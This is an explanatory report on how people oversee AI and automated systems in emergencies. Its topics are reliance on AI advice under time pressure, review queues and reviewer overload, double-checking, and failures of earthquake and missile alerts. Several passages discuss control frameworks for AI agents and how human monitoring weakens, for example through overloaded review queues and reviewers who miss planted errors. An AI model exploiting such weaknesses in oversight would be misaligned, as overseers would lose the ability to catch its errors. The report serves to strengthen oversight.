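Other experiments have also found that people rely more on AI when they have less time, although the effects are often small. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. On a scale from 0 for ignoring the AI's estimate to 1 for adopting it, their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (P = .017). *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost the same averages, 0.49 and 0.55, and seems to describe the same experiment, so the two papers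 should count as one result. The scale does not distinguish between relying on good advice and relying on bad advice.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated face recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Its advice improved their accuracy at every time limit, and most at 2 seconds.

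When the system was wrong, its advice made people less accurate at all three time limits. But each participant saw only two wrong decisions at each limit, which is very few for testing whether hurrying makes people accept more errors. Hua and colleagues also ran an earlier version with easier photographs and found a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

### Which part of the decision is hurried

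Time pressure can also make people follow AI less. *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) separated the time people had to study a problem from the time they then had to weigh the AI's suggestion, using tasks in spatial reasoning and estimating counts. The effect of having less time to study the problem depended on the task. People generally tended to keep their first answer, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to weigh its suggestion.

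One possible explanation is anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they encounter and adjust it with effort. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people under time pressure stop adjusting sooner. Hurried people would then stay close to whichever came first, the AI's answer or their own view.

This fits the participants who saw the advice about the aliens before answering, and it might fit the Copenhagen dispatchers. Alerts appeared on average about 80 seconds into the call, when many dispatchers had probably formed an impression of what was wrong. It fits the face-matching results less well, because those participants answered first and still relied most on the system when they had the least time. Perhaps after a two-second look they weren't confident enough in their own answer to keep it.

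Whether the county's duty officer sees the AI's recommendation before or after forming a judgment could therefore matter as much as how much time the officer has. An officer who sees "evacuate zone 4" before assessing the zone may agree too quickly. If the officer has already spent an hour deciding that the zone is safe, the same recommendation may be dismissed too readily.

### Asking for the person's judgement first

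If anchoring is part of the problem, one remedy is to hide the recommendation until the person has made a first judgement. In the alien experiment, this reduced the share of bad advice that people followed under time pressure from 59% to 44%. People also took 14 seconds longer per alien, and the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two experiments in which people screened luggage X-rays with 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Time pressure made people without an aid perform worse. It also harmed people who saw an aid's advice before inspecting the image, but not those who inspected the image first. In both experiments, people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

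Kokje (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying the AI's input and showing it selectively can reduce over-reliance, but that people then disregard correct advice more often.

Having the officer make a judgment before seeing the system's proposal may also be the wrong choice when time is very short. The University of Chicago reports an experiment on essay writing in which participants with too little time did better if they could use a language model from the start, while those with enough time did better with late access or none. Essay writing is very different from dispatching an ambulance, but a similar reversal seems plausible in an emergency. A fourteen-second delay matters much more when somebody needs chest compressions than in an evacuation that will take three hours, where the officer could mark the streets most at risk before seeing the proposal.

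### Explanations

An explanation can make all of an AI's advice more convincing instead of helping people tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations written by a language model relied on the AI more than people who saw only its prediction. Much of the increase came when the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not improve. The most persuasive explanations also made people much slower. The finding about wrong predictions came from an exploratory analysis, so another experiment should test it.

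Explanations did better against the opposite failure, ignoring correct advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested ways of presenting AI advice on tutoring decisions, using both tutors and people from an online panel. Written reasons significantly reduced the errors people made when the AI was right (P = .004), but highlighting the relevant passages did not (P = .134). Tutors ignored correct advice more often than the online panel when they saw only the AI's label or when they saw highlighted passages, with or without written reasons. The two groups did not differ significantly when they saw written reasons alone.

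In Copenhagen, the main problem was that dispatchers ignored the AI's advice, so giving them a reason might help. The reason would have to be very short, such as the caller's words that triggered the alert, because the dispatcher is listening and talking at the same time. Amann and colleagues cite evidence that a transparent model can make errors harder to detect, possibly because users have too much information to process. They also warn that the explanation often comes from a separate program that approximates the model and may give a reason the model did not use. A dispatcher in the middle of a call has no practical way to check for this.

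### Training and experience

Blomberg and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they should have taught the dispatchers more about the model. That is reasonable, but they did not test whether it would have helped. Training that encourages dispatchers to follow the model's alerts would also increase the number of unnecessary ambulances, unless it taught them which alerts to believe.

Some evidence suggests that experienced people are less prone both to following wrong AI advice and to holding on to their own wrong judgements. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, doctors and medical students diagnosed middle-ear infections with advice from an invented AI. On the study's index of automation bias, values above 1 mean that the advice was misleading people towards wrong diagnoses. Students scored 1.4, and doctors with at least 11 years of experience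 scored 0.9. A similar index for holding on to one's own wrong diagnosis was 1.1 for students and 0.68 for these doctors.

Years of medical practice are very different from an afternoon's training on a new tool, and the experienced radiologists still did badly when the suggestions were wrong. Feedback on real cases might be a better use of training time. Copenhagen could, for example, use the cardiac arrest registry to show dispatchers which ignored alerts were right. They would learn that they missed 22 arrests with a correct alert on the screen, but also that most of the alerts they ignored were false, so it is hard to predict whether they would trust the model more.

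### Fewer alerts

Blomberg and colleagues also recommend making the alerts more specific, but this would be difficult. Per 10,000 calls, the model found 56 arrests and raised 258 false alarms. If it still found 56 arrests but raised only 129 false alarms, just 30% of its alerts would be right. For half of them to be right, it would have to eliminate almost four fifths of its false alarms without missing any more arrests. Current speech and language models may come closer to this than a model from 2018. Raising the old model's alert threshold would be easier, but it would probably make the model miss more arrests.

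The service could also hide an alert if the dispatcher has already sent the full response. This could remove many interruptions, since about two thirds of the patients with false alerts got that response anyway. But the remaining alerts would be those where the dispatcher and the model disagree, and only about one in 29 of those was right, so dispatchers would have even more reason to distrust the alerts they still saw. The service would probably need to tell them in advance that most of these alerts will be false, and ask for one quick check, such as whether the patient is breathing normally, instead of an immediate ambulance.

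### Would the AI decide better alone?

If hurried people check AI badly, an agency might do better to let the software decide. *Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025) offers some support for this, but the study's design greatly limits it. The paper reports that its AI made 88% of decisions correctly in disaster scenarios, while people with experience of disasters managed 63.3%.

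The 61 participants were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 "stakeholders" in rescue or relief work. They used a website to label tweets, satellite images and drone images without help from AI, for example as showing severe or little damage. The study did not vary time pressure, and nobody had to send a crew or evacuate a street. It therefore compares two ways of labelling images and messages, and does not test whether a person in a hurry improves or worsens an AI's decisions.

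The labels also favoured the AI. Dcruz and colleagues counted answers as correct if they matched the datasets used to train their models, in which they had merged some categories. "Mild damage" in a tweet counted as "little or no damage", but "minor damage" in a satellite image counted as "major damage". The AI could learn these conventions from thousands of examples, but a sensible person could easily get them wrong. Two of the AI's results also seem inconsistent. It reportedly got the maximum score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios yet averaged 1.4, which is too low unless the figures come from different runs.

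Experiments that did limit people's time give better support for letting AI decide. In *The PERFORM Study*, the accuracy of doctors in specialist training on obstetrics and gynaecology questions fell from 73.2% to 49.6% under a time limit. Language models' accuracy fell from 76.9% to 67.5%. Some of the doctors' drop came from harder questions. After adjusting for this, their accuracy under time pressure was 56.5%, still well below the models'. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people with an aid also did worse on average than the aid alone, and the same was mostly true in the luggage experiments by Rieger and Manzey.

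These tasks have one correct answer, and everything needed to find it is on the screen. An evacuation order also depends on facts the software may not have, such as whether the northern road is passable. Even in Copenhagen, where the question was simple, it is unclear whether the model or the dispatchers made better decisions, because the model detected more cardiac arrests but raised more than six times as many false alarms.

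People can also improve on the AI when it is less accurate. In the alien experiment, the AI alone scored 70%, and hurried participants who saw its advice first averaged 74%. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants in half by how often they followed bad advice. Under time pressure, the half that followed it less often did better than both the AI alone and people without AI. The other half did not do significantly better than the AI alone. This is partly true by definition, because people who accept fewer mistakes score higher, but the pattern remained when the researchers sorted people by how they behaved in the first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

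## Whether more people checking means more control

When one hurried officer checks an AI's recommendations badly, an agency can add staff. They can divide the recommendations, so that each recommendation gets more time, or two of them can check the same recommendation, so that one catches what the other misses. Both options draw on the same few staff.

### How a review queue grows

Suppose three reviewers in the flooded county approve or reject the system's recommendations, and a review takes four minutes on average. Together they can handle 45 recommendations an hour. Recommendations arrive at random times and some take much longer to review than others, so a queue forms whenever several difficult ones arrive close together.

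| Recommendations per hour | Share of reviewers' time in use | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 67% | 44% | 2 minutes |
| 40 | 89% | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 44 | 98% | 96% | 57 minutes |

The waits come on top of the review itself. They follow from a standard formula in queueing theory, which *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, applies to human oversight:

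Average wait = P / (cμ − λ)

Here c is the number of reviewers, μ is how many reviews each can do per hour, λ is how many recommendations arrive per hour, and P is the chance that a new recommendation finds every reviewer busy. At 40 arrivals an hour, the wait is 0.80 / (45 − 40) = 0.16 hours, or about 10 minutes. The denominator is the spare capacity. When arrivals rise by 10%, from 40 to 44 an hour, it falls from five reviews an hour to one, which makes the wait about six times as long.

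The 57-minute wait is a long-run average. A queue that starts empty would take days to reach it at that rate, so waits on a single night would probably be shorter. Above 45 recommendations an hour, there is no long-run average because the backlog keeps growing. At 60 an hour, the backlog grows by 15 every hour, and after four hours a new recommendation waits about 80 minutes.

When 44 recommendations arrive each hour, adding a fourth reviewer would cut the average wait to less than two minutes. The three existing reviewers could cut it by about as much by spending three minutes on each recommendation instead of four. At two in the morning, shorter reviews are much easier to arrange than a fourth reviewer, and an agency that monitors only waiting times would see them as an improvement.

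Reviewers may have good reasons to cut corners in this way. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team that checks AI output while other tasks wait for the same people. When work backs up, the best policy in the model is to check fewer outputs and spend less time on each, because every minute of checking delays everything else. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real reviewers. If it holds in practice, telling staff to be more careful will not help much, since they may already be making the best use of too little time.

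In the same model, AI can lengthen a queue while saving time on the average task. Suppose one officer handles six incidents an hour, and each takes exactly six minutes without AI. With AI, each takes three minutes, but one in twenty contains an error that later takes the officer another 45 minutes to fix. The average time per incident falls from 6 to 5.25 minutes, but the average wait rises from 4.5 to 13 minutes because other incidents have to wait while the officer fixes an error.

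The simple formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, but an emergency can easily trigger many at once. This happened to Waymo's driverless taxis when much of San Francisco lost power in December 2025. The cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask for confirmation before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. The requests spiked and created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

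Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars started having trouble. Having a car request human help is a sensible rule when one car can't handle a situation, but the operator also needs a plan for when all the cars need help with the same problem at once.

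### How many people or robots one person can supervise

Emergency services have long limited the number of people who report to one supervisor, known as the span of control. The Incident Command System traditionally advises three to seven, with five as the usual target. This works partly because crews make most of their own decisions. If each of five crews needed a four-minute decision every 20 minutes, they would take up all of their supervisor's time, and a crew that asked while the supervisor was busy with another would have to wait.

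A similar calculation gives the maximum number of robots one person can supervise. If each robot can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the maximum is five, and only if no two robots need help at the same time.

Robots in use today can need far more attention than that. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise with a German organisation that responds to nuclear accidents. In one mission, an operator drove a robot through a door and used its arm to put a battery-sized "radioactive" object into a shielded container. A second operator drove another robot behind it just to film it from outside, so one working robot took two people. Missions lasted about 65 minutes on average, and two of the three trainees needed extra help. Chiou and colleagues also took part as operators, and identified the demands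 on the operator's attention as the main limit on performance.

These robots had no autonomy, so the exercise is an extreme case. Chiou and colleagues suggest letting robots gradually take over parts of the task. That would free some of the operator's attention, but the operator would then have to decide which robot to look at.

Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues (2019), in *An Alert-Generation Framework for Improving Resiliency in Human-Supervised, Multi-Agent Teams*, propose software to help with that choice. It repeatedly simulates how a disaster mission might continue and warns the supervisor about tasks that are likely to fail. The supervisor decides beforehand which situations deserve an alert. They demonstrate the software on example scenarios, which can show that it finds problems but not that a tired supervisor will act on its alerts. This limitation matters because the dispatchers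 in Copenhagen ignored many correct alerts.

### Choosing what people review

An agency that cannot add reviewers can give its existing reviewers less to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions. People would still review actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact, or that the system has low confidence in. If the load still exceeds the maximum, the agency must slow the system down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

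Suppose 14 of the 44 recommendations an hour in the county are boat assignments that a dispatcher can easily reverse. If those go out without review, 30 are left to check, and the average wait falls from 57 minutes to 2. But it is hard to decide which cases are low-risk. A system's confidence can be a poor guide, because the system may be confident when it is wrong, and sending a boat is reversible only if no one else needed that boat in the meantime.

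The county could also keep every review but handle the most urgent recommendations first. At 40 recommendations an hour, if the most urgent quarter always go to the next free reviewer, they wait about 1.4 minutes on average and the rest wait about 12. This needs no extra staff, but someone again has to decide what is urgent, and an urgent case misclassified as less urgent can wait a long time.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes an explicit cap on the total time an institution spends on review, for example 100 hours a week. The cap is meant to make the institution decide openly which cases to review, rather than let the quality of reviews decline unnoticed, so that others can audit and contest the decision. It does not add capacity. A cap seems right for an emergency centre too, but reviewers in this design take cases in order of arrival, and in a flood urgent cases would need to go first.

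The design in *SARC* is stricter. If no reviewer can respond while an action is still reversible, the software must treat the action as rejected. In the worked example, a purchase order of at least €50,000 lapses if nobody approves it within ten minutes. This "do nothing" default suits a purchase better than an evacuation. *SARC* also suggests sending cases to people earlier as one remedy for long waits, but notes elsewhere that stricter escalation rules increase the number of cases. Sending cases earlier gives reviewers more time for each one only if it does not also add many more cases.

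The software might send a smaller share of cases to people as the queue grows. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a review centre in which the cost of delay rises ever more steeply as cases accumulate. A doubtful recommendation worth sending to a person at nine in the evening may therefore not be worth sending at two in the morning if the queue has grown. People would then decide the smallest share of cases on the worst night, as they would with time limits on waiting for an officer.

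### What a second checker adds

If one reviewer catches 70% of the system's errors, a second who is equally accurate and works independently will catch 70% of the errors the first missed. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% and catch 91%. Five such reviewers would catch more than 99%.

This calculation fails if some errors are invisible to every reviewer. Suppose 15% of the errors are in the shared picture, such as a rescue request that the filter dropped, and nobody who works from that picture can see them. A reviewer who catches 70% of all errors must then catch 82% of the visible ones. Two such reviewers together catch 97% of the visible errors, but that is only 82% of all errors.

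| Number of reviewers | Errors caught if fully independent | Errors caught if 15% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 91% | 82% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 85.0% |

With two reviewers, the shared picture doubles the proportion of errors that get through, from 9% to 18%. Adding more reviewers cannot raise the proportion caught above 85%. A county that tested its reviewers one at a time would not notice the problem, because a single reviewer catches 70% of errors with or without the shared picture.

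Double-checking also takes reviewers' time. If the three reviewers checked all 30 recommendations an hour twice, they would need to do 60 reviews an hour but could manage only 45. If they double-checked only the ten that would be hardest to undo, they would do 40 reviews an hour, and the average wait for a review would rise from 2 minutes to about 10. The county would have to judge whether catching more errors is worth the longer wait.

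### Whether people check less when others also check

Even when reviewers have different information, they may not behave independently. Psychologists call it *social loafing* when people put less effort into a shared task. Social loafing might weaken double checks, because each person can assume the other will find the error.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) tested whether crews make fewer mistakes than individuals when using automation. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 48 students flew a simulated aircraft alone and 48 pairs flew it together. An automated aid announced events and told the students how to respond, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that their gauges and map were always right.

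On average, crews overlooked 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction did not help, and neither did telling students they had to verify. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 with normal training to 2.59, but did not reduce the number of events they overlooked.

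The co-pilot in this experiment could give only part of their attention to checking, because they also had 75 multiplication problems to solve. Only the pilot pressed the buttons. A colleague in an emergency centre may be just as busy, so the extra task makes the experiment more realistic, but it leaves open whether pairs failed because they relied on each other or because they were distracted.

Researchers in Berlin studied this by counting how often people checked. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, report that Domeinski and colleagues found in 2007 that people who believed a crewmate was monitoring the same automated process checked it less often. That experiment did not compare a pair's combined work with one person's, but Cymek and colleagues did, with 36 participants who ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. The participants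 monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks, and could check each of its 144 decisions against the raw data.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 decisions, while people with a partner checked 85 each. Together, each pair covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone. If partners had each checked as many decisions as people working alone, and had done so independently, each pair would have covered about 137. The experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. The automation also never failed, so there were no errors for people to miss by checking less.

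Two later experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), did include failures. People who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs together again did no better than individuals. But when people sharing the work expected feedback on their own performance, they did about as well as those working alone, and pairs then did better than individuals. In an earlier study of 46 people, *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), expecting individual feedback also made the drop in checking smaller.

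Double checking has done better in newer experiments. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), participants searched noisy images for the letter E, as a stand-in for reading mammograms. In the first experiment, with 60 people, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. Individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 65% Cymek calculates for two people working independently. Pairs also raised more false alarms, 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for individuals.

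In the second experiment, with 57 people, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from a first inspector. Cymek had scripted the marks, which were correct for most of the session and then stopped, leaving nine targets unmarked. Second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but pairs still found 67% of the nine targets, while people working alone found 36%.

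The difference from the chemical plant may come from how much one person leaves undone. A partner can add little when one person checks 78% of the decisions, but much more when one person finds 40% of the targets. The plant operators also had other tasks competing for their attention. Staff in an emergency centre resemble both groups, because they do several things at once and probably miss a good deal when they hurry. A second checker will probably add something there, but less than the gain calculated for independent people.

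Adding still more people could mean that fewer errors are caught. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studies the safety of nuclear facilities, in which each additional person lowers everyone's reliability by about 15%. In that calculation, crews of two or three do better than one person, but larger crews eventually do worse. If each extra reviewer in the county lowered the individual detection rate of 70% by 15 percentage points, two reviewers would together catch 80% of errors, three 78% and four 68%. Nobody has shown that effort falls this steeply in an emergency centre, so these figures only illustrate the risk.

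### When the other checker is a machine

A person who checks an AI system is already the second checker, even when working alone. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half of the experiment resembled a normal inspection by one person. In the other half, people received boards on which a robot had supposedly marked the defects. The robot's marks were complete for the first three quarters of the session, but after that five defects were unmarked.

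People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five defects, while people working after the robot found 3.3 (P = .029). Yet both groups searched almost all of each board, took about the same time and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that those working after the robot looked at the defects without really processing them. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only five critical defects.

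In a separate experiment with 80 students in Skitka's NASA report, those with an automated aid missed, on average, 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while those without one missed 0.18 of the same events. The aid still raised the number of correct responses overall, to 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 without it.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking how long reviewers spend on each case, among other measures. A drop in that time would be a useful warning, but reviewers may miss more errors without spending less time. In the circuit-board study, the students who missed more defects spent as long on the boards as everyone else.

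### Making the checks independent

Reviewers need at least one source that does not come from the shared picture. The two reviewers who together catch 82% of errors could be joined by a third who phones crews and residents on the ground. If the third reviewer catches half of what the others missed, including errors in the map, the total rises to 91%. No number of additional people studying the map could catch that many. The third reviewer has to call someone who can see the street, since a colleague at the fire station may be reading from the same dashboard.

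Giving people separate tasks can also help, because in the experiments people had the most reason to relax when their work duplicated someone else's. The county could ask one officer to confirm that the northern road is open and another to compare the flood forecast with the upstream gauge, instead of asking both whether the evacuation order looks right. Each could then find problems that the other would not. But each question would get only one check, so for the few questions where a mistake would be worst, the county may still want two people to answer separately before comparing answers.

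Every check should have a named person who later learns how well they did. If the plan says only "Headquarters verifies the route", three people there may each assume that another has phoned the crew. Naming the person prevents this, and the Berlin experiments suggest that expecting individual feedback restores much of the lost effort. The feedback should cover errors caught and missed, not the number of rejections.

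To measure how many errors reviewers miss, an agency can plant some. Airport scanners insert fake images of weapons among the real bags, partly because people who rarely find what they are looking for get worse at spotting it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes the same for people who approve the actions of AI agents. The estimates will be rough, since a reviewer who catches 14 of 20 planted errors might have a true rate between about 50% and 85%. Some of the planted errors should be in the map itself, where only someone with another source can find them. In a live centre, if a reviewer approves a planted order, the software must block it before it reaches a crew. During a real flood, the county should probably stop planting errors, because each one takes four minutes that a reviewer could spend on a real recommendation.

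## Public warnings with and without a person in between

Officials control some public warnings much more directly than others. Software sends earthquake alerts by itself because an earthquake leaves only seconds to warn people, while every check on an evacuation order takes minutes. Officials decide on most flood, fire and missile warnings, and some residents ask a chatbot what is going on.

### Why nobody approves an earthquake alert

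Google's Android Earthquake Alerts uses phones as seismometers. A stationary phone can sense the first waves of an earthquake, which are fast and do little damage. It then sends a signal and its rough location to Google's servers. The servers compare signals from many phones, estimate the earthquake's size and position, and alert people before the slower, destructive waves arrive. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026) reports that the first waves travel at about four miles (6.4 km) a second and the destructive ones at roughly half that speed.

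Requiring a person to approve an earthquake alert would reduce the warning time. In a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in Türkiye in April 2025, the first alert went out 8 seconds after the start, according to *Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025). By then the destructive waves had travelled about 26 km, and somebody 100 km away had roughly 23 seconds left. If an officer had taken one minute to approve the alert, the waves would have reached everyone within about 218 km before the warning did.

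People can still control such a system, but only before the earthquake, by choosing thresholds and testing the software, or afterwards, by cancelling a false alert and repairing what caused it.

### Türkiye, 2023: an alert that was far too weak

Google's earthquake alert system was running in Türkiye when the two earthquakes of 6 February 2023 struck. Its strongest alert, "Take Action", fills the screen and sounds an alarm even if the phone is on Do Not Disturb. The weaker "Be Aware" alert does not override that setting. The first earthquake struck at 4:17 a.m., so most people needed the strong alert to wake up. The table uses figures from the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*.

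| | Take Action alerts | Be Aware alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake, as sent | 469 | about 500,000 |
| First earthquake, simulated later with a revised algorithm | 10 million | 67 million |
| Second earthquake, as sent | 8,158 | just under 4 million |

The software estimated the first earthquake at magnitude 4.5 to 4.9, but it was a 7.8. Because the scale is logarithmic, the earthquake released more than 20,000 times as much energy as estimated. With a correct estimate, people could have had up to 35 seconds to find safety.

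The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* lists three causes of the failure. The software looked at too short a stretch of data to see how strong the earthquake became. It relied on too many phones with poor sensor data. The weaker alerts also made phones vibrate, which further interfered with the detection of shaking. The Decoder describes the system as using classic signal-processing rules, to which Google is now adding AI forecasting models, so the 2023 failure was one of ordinary automation.

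Google says it has fixed all three problems. The simulation is weak evidence for this because Google's engineers tested the new algorithm on the same earthquake that had shown them what to change. Stogaitis also reports that the median error of the first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. But very large earthquakes, which kill the most people, are so rare that the median barely reflects how accurate the estimates are for them.

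Later earthquakes are a better test. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a precision of 99% and a median warning of 56 seconds before weak shaking for the April 2025 earthquake. It reports over 16 million users alerted, while Google's own blog post had reported over 11 million alerts. That earthquake was much smaller than the one in 2023. In June 2026, earthquakes of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5 struck Venezuela about 39 seconds apart, and Google's system treated the overlapping waves as one large event. It alerted 11.4 million people, nearly 1.4 million of them at the highest level, in a country without a national warning system. These are Google's figures, and it was too early to say how many lives the alerts had saved, but the system clearly did not repeat its 2023 failure.

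### Who controls a warning system that a company runs

Google chooses the thresholds, algorithm and wording of these alerts, and decides what to publish about them. In 2023 it told the BBC that the system had "performed well". BBC reporters then spent months looking for people in the earthquake zone who had received a Take Action alert before the shaking, and found none. Google's researchers published the figures in *Science* in July 2025, about 29 months after the earthquake.

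A government that had relied on the alerts could not have known in the meantime that it needed something else. Google says its system supplements national ones and does not replace them. Harold Tobin, who directs a seismic network in the north-western United States, raised the concern with the BBC that some governments may decide they don't need to build their own because Google has one. This concern now applies to more countries, since Kerns (2026), in *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter*, reports that Google extended the alerts in October 2026 from 98 countries and regions to more than 200.

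Brazil's national seismic network could do little about a false earthquake alert that Google sent in February 2025. At about 2 a.m., phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro received a warning of a magnitude 5.5 earthquake off the coast. The network had recorded nothing, although its instruments can detect tremors below magnitude 2, according to Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025). The network could contradict the alert and tell people where to find official information, but only Google could switch the system off. Google did so for the whole country and apologised, as Android Central's *Google shuts down its earthquake alerts in Brazil after a warning failure* reports. Brazil has few earthquakes, so the pause probably did little harm. In a country with many earthquakes and no other warning system, the company could make the same decision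 alone and leave people without any warning.

### Nevada, 2025: a public system with a false alarm

A public agency can also send false alerts. The US Geological Survey (USGS) runs ShakeAlert, which uses dedicated seismometers. On 4 December 2025, the system sent an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened, and phones sounded as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area.

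USGS (2026) traced the error to five seismometers. Faulty communications produced false readings from three of them, a fourth malfunctioned, and the fifth picked up local noise in a city. The software has safeguards against such signals, but they did not stop this combination.

ShakeAlert (2025) published an automatic summary five minutes after the alert, which already showed that none of the five stations was within 100 km of the supposed epicentre. This strongly suggested a false alarm, because a real earthquake would normally reach the nearest stations first. Requiring a reading from one of those stations would probably have blocked the alert, but it could also delay or block a real warning where stations are sparse or where the earthquake has cut their connection. ShakeAlert sends alerts to all phones in the affected area from magnitude 5.0. Raising that threshold to 6.0 would have prevented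 this false alarm, but it would also prevent every real warning between the two values.

SFist (2025) reports that USGS posted an apology at 8:45 a.m., about 38 minutes after the alert, and that the system had delivered more than 170 real alerts since 2019. One false alarm among that many is a good record for a system that has seconds to decide. Six days later, members of Congress wrote to USGS, crediting it with removing the alert quickly and asking what criteria determine whether an alert goes out (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, 2025). USGS explained the causes 40 days after the false alarm. A false alarm is easier to notice than a missing one, which partly explains why Google took so much longer. But USGS also answers to legislators who can demand an explanation, while the Turkish residents who slept through the first earthquake had no comparable way to question Google.

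### Hawaii, 2018: one person could send, and nobody was ready to correct

The human part of the process failed in Hawaii, Valencia and Los Angeles. AI made none of the decisions in these cases, but they are relevant because people often propose human approval as the safeguard against a machine's mistakes.

On 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii announced an incoming ballistic missile and added that this was not a drill. James Wiley, an adviser at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), set out what had happened in Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency had started an unannounced drill during the change of shifts. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the sentence "this is not a drill". Other officers in the room understood that it was an exercise. The officer at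 the alert terminal stated afterwards that they had heard only the other sentence and believed the threat was real. (The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so it could not judge whether this was true.)

The officer picked a live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", which was worded the same for tests and real alerts, and the officer clicked "yes". A person had formally approved the message, but only the officer who had just made the mistake could have caught it. Phone companies and most broadcasters passed the alert on within seconds and had no discretion to question it.

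The correction took 38 minutes:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:09–8:10 | The agency's director tells the governor that the alert is false, and tells the military command that there is no missile |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
| 8:26 | The agency calls FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and gets no answer |
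| 8:30 | It reaches FEMA, and they agree on the type of message within 45 seconds |
| 8:31 | An official starts to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, television and radio |

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency knew within about two minutes that the alert was false, but it did not send a correction right away. In a statement that day, the agency wrote that it had sent the correction after "getting authorization" from FEMA (Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, 2018). The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found in *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) that the agency did not need anyone's permission. Its staff knew this but thought it prudent to get advice after such a serious mistake.

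Even the calls to FEMA account for only about five of the 38 minutes. Most of the rest passed before the first call or while an official was preparing the message, because the agency had never planned for a false alert and had no text ready. (The governor could not repeat the correction on Twitter sooner because he did not know his password.)

The cancellation at 8:12 only stopped the alert from reaching more phones, such as those that had been out of range. It did not remove the message from screens or tell anyone that they were safe. A county that buys AI software with a "cancel" button should find out which of these things the button does. In 2018, FEMA did not require alert software to have a cancel button or to let the sender preview a message, but it agreed to change this after the inspector general's review.

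Hawaii now requires two officers to validate every alert and test. In his Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis (2018) argued that a second sign-off would have prevented the false alert, because only the officer at the terminal had misunderstood the drill. This seems right and fits the evidence on double checks, since the second officer would have had information that the first had missed. The agency also prepared a standard text for corrections, which is probably the more useful change because it does not slow down genuine warnings.

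### Valencia, 2024: many people involved and an alert that came late

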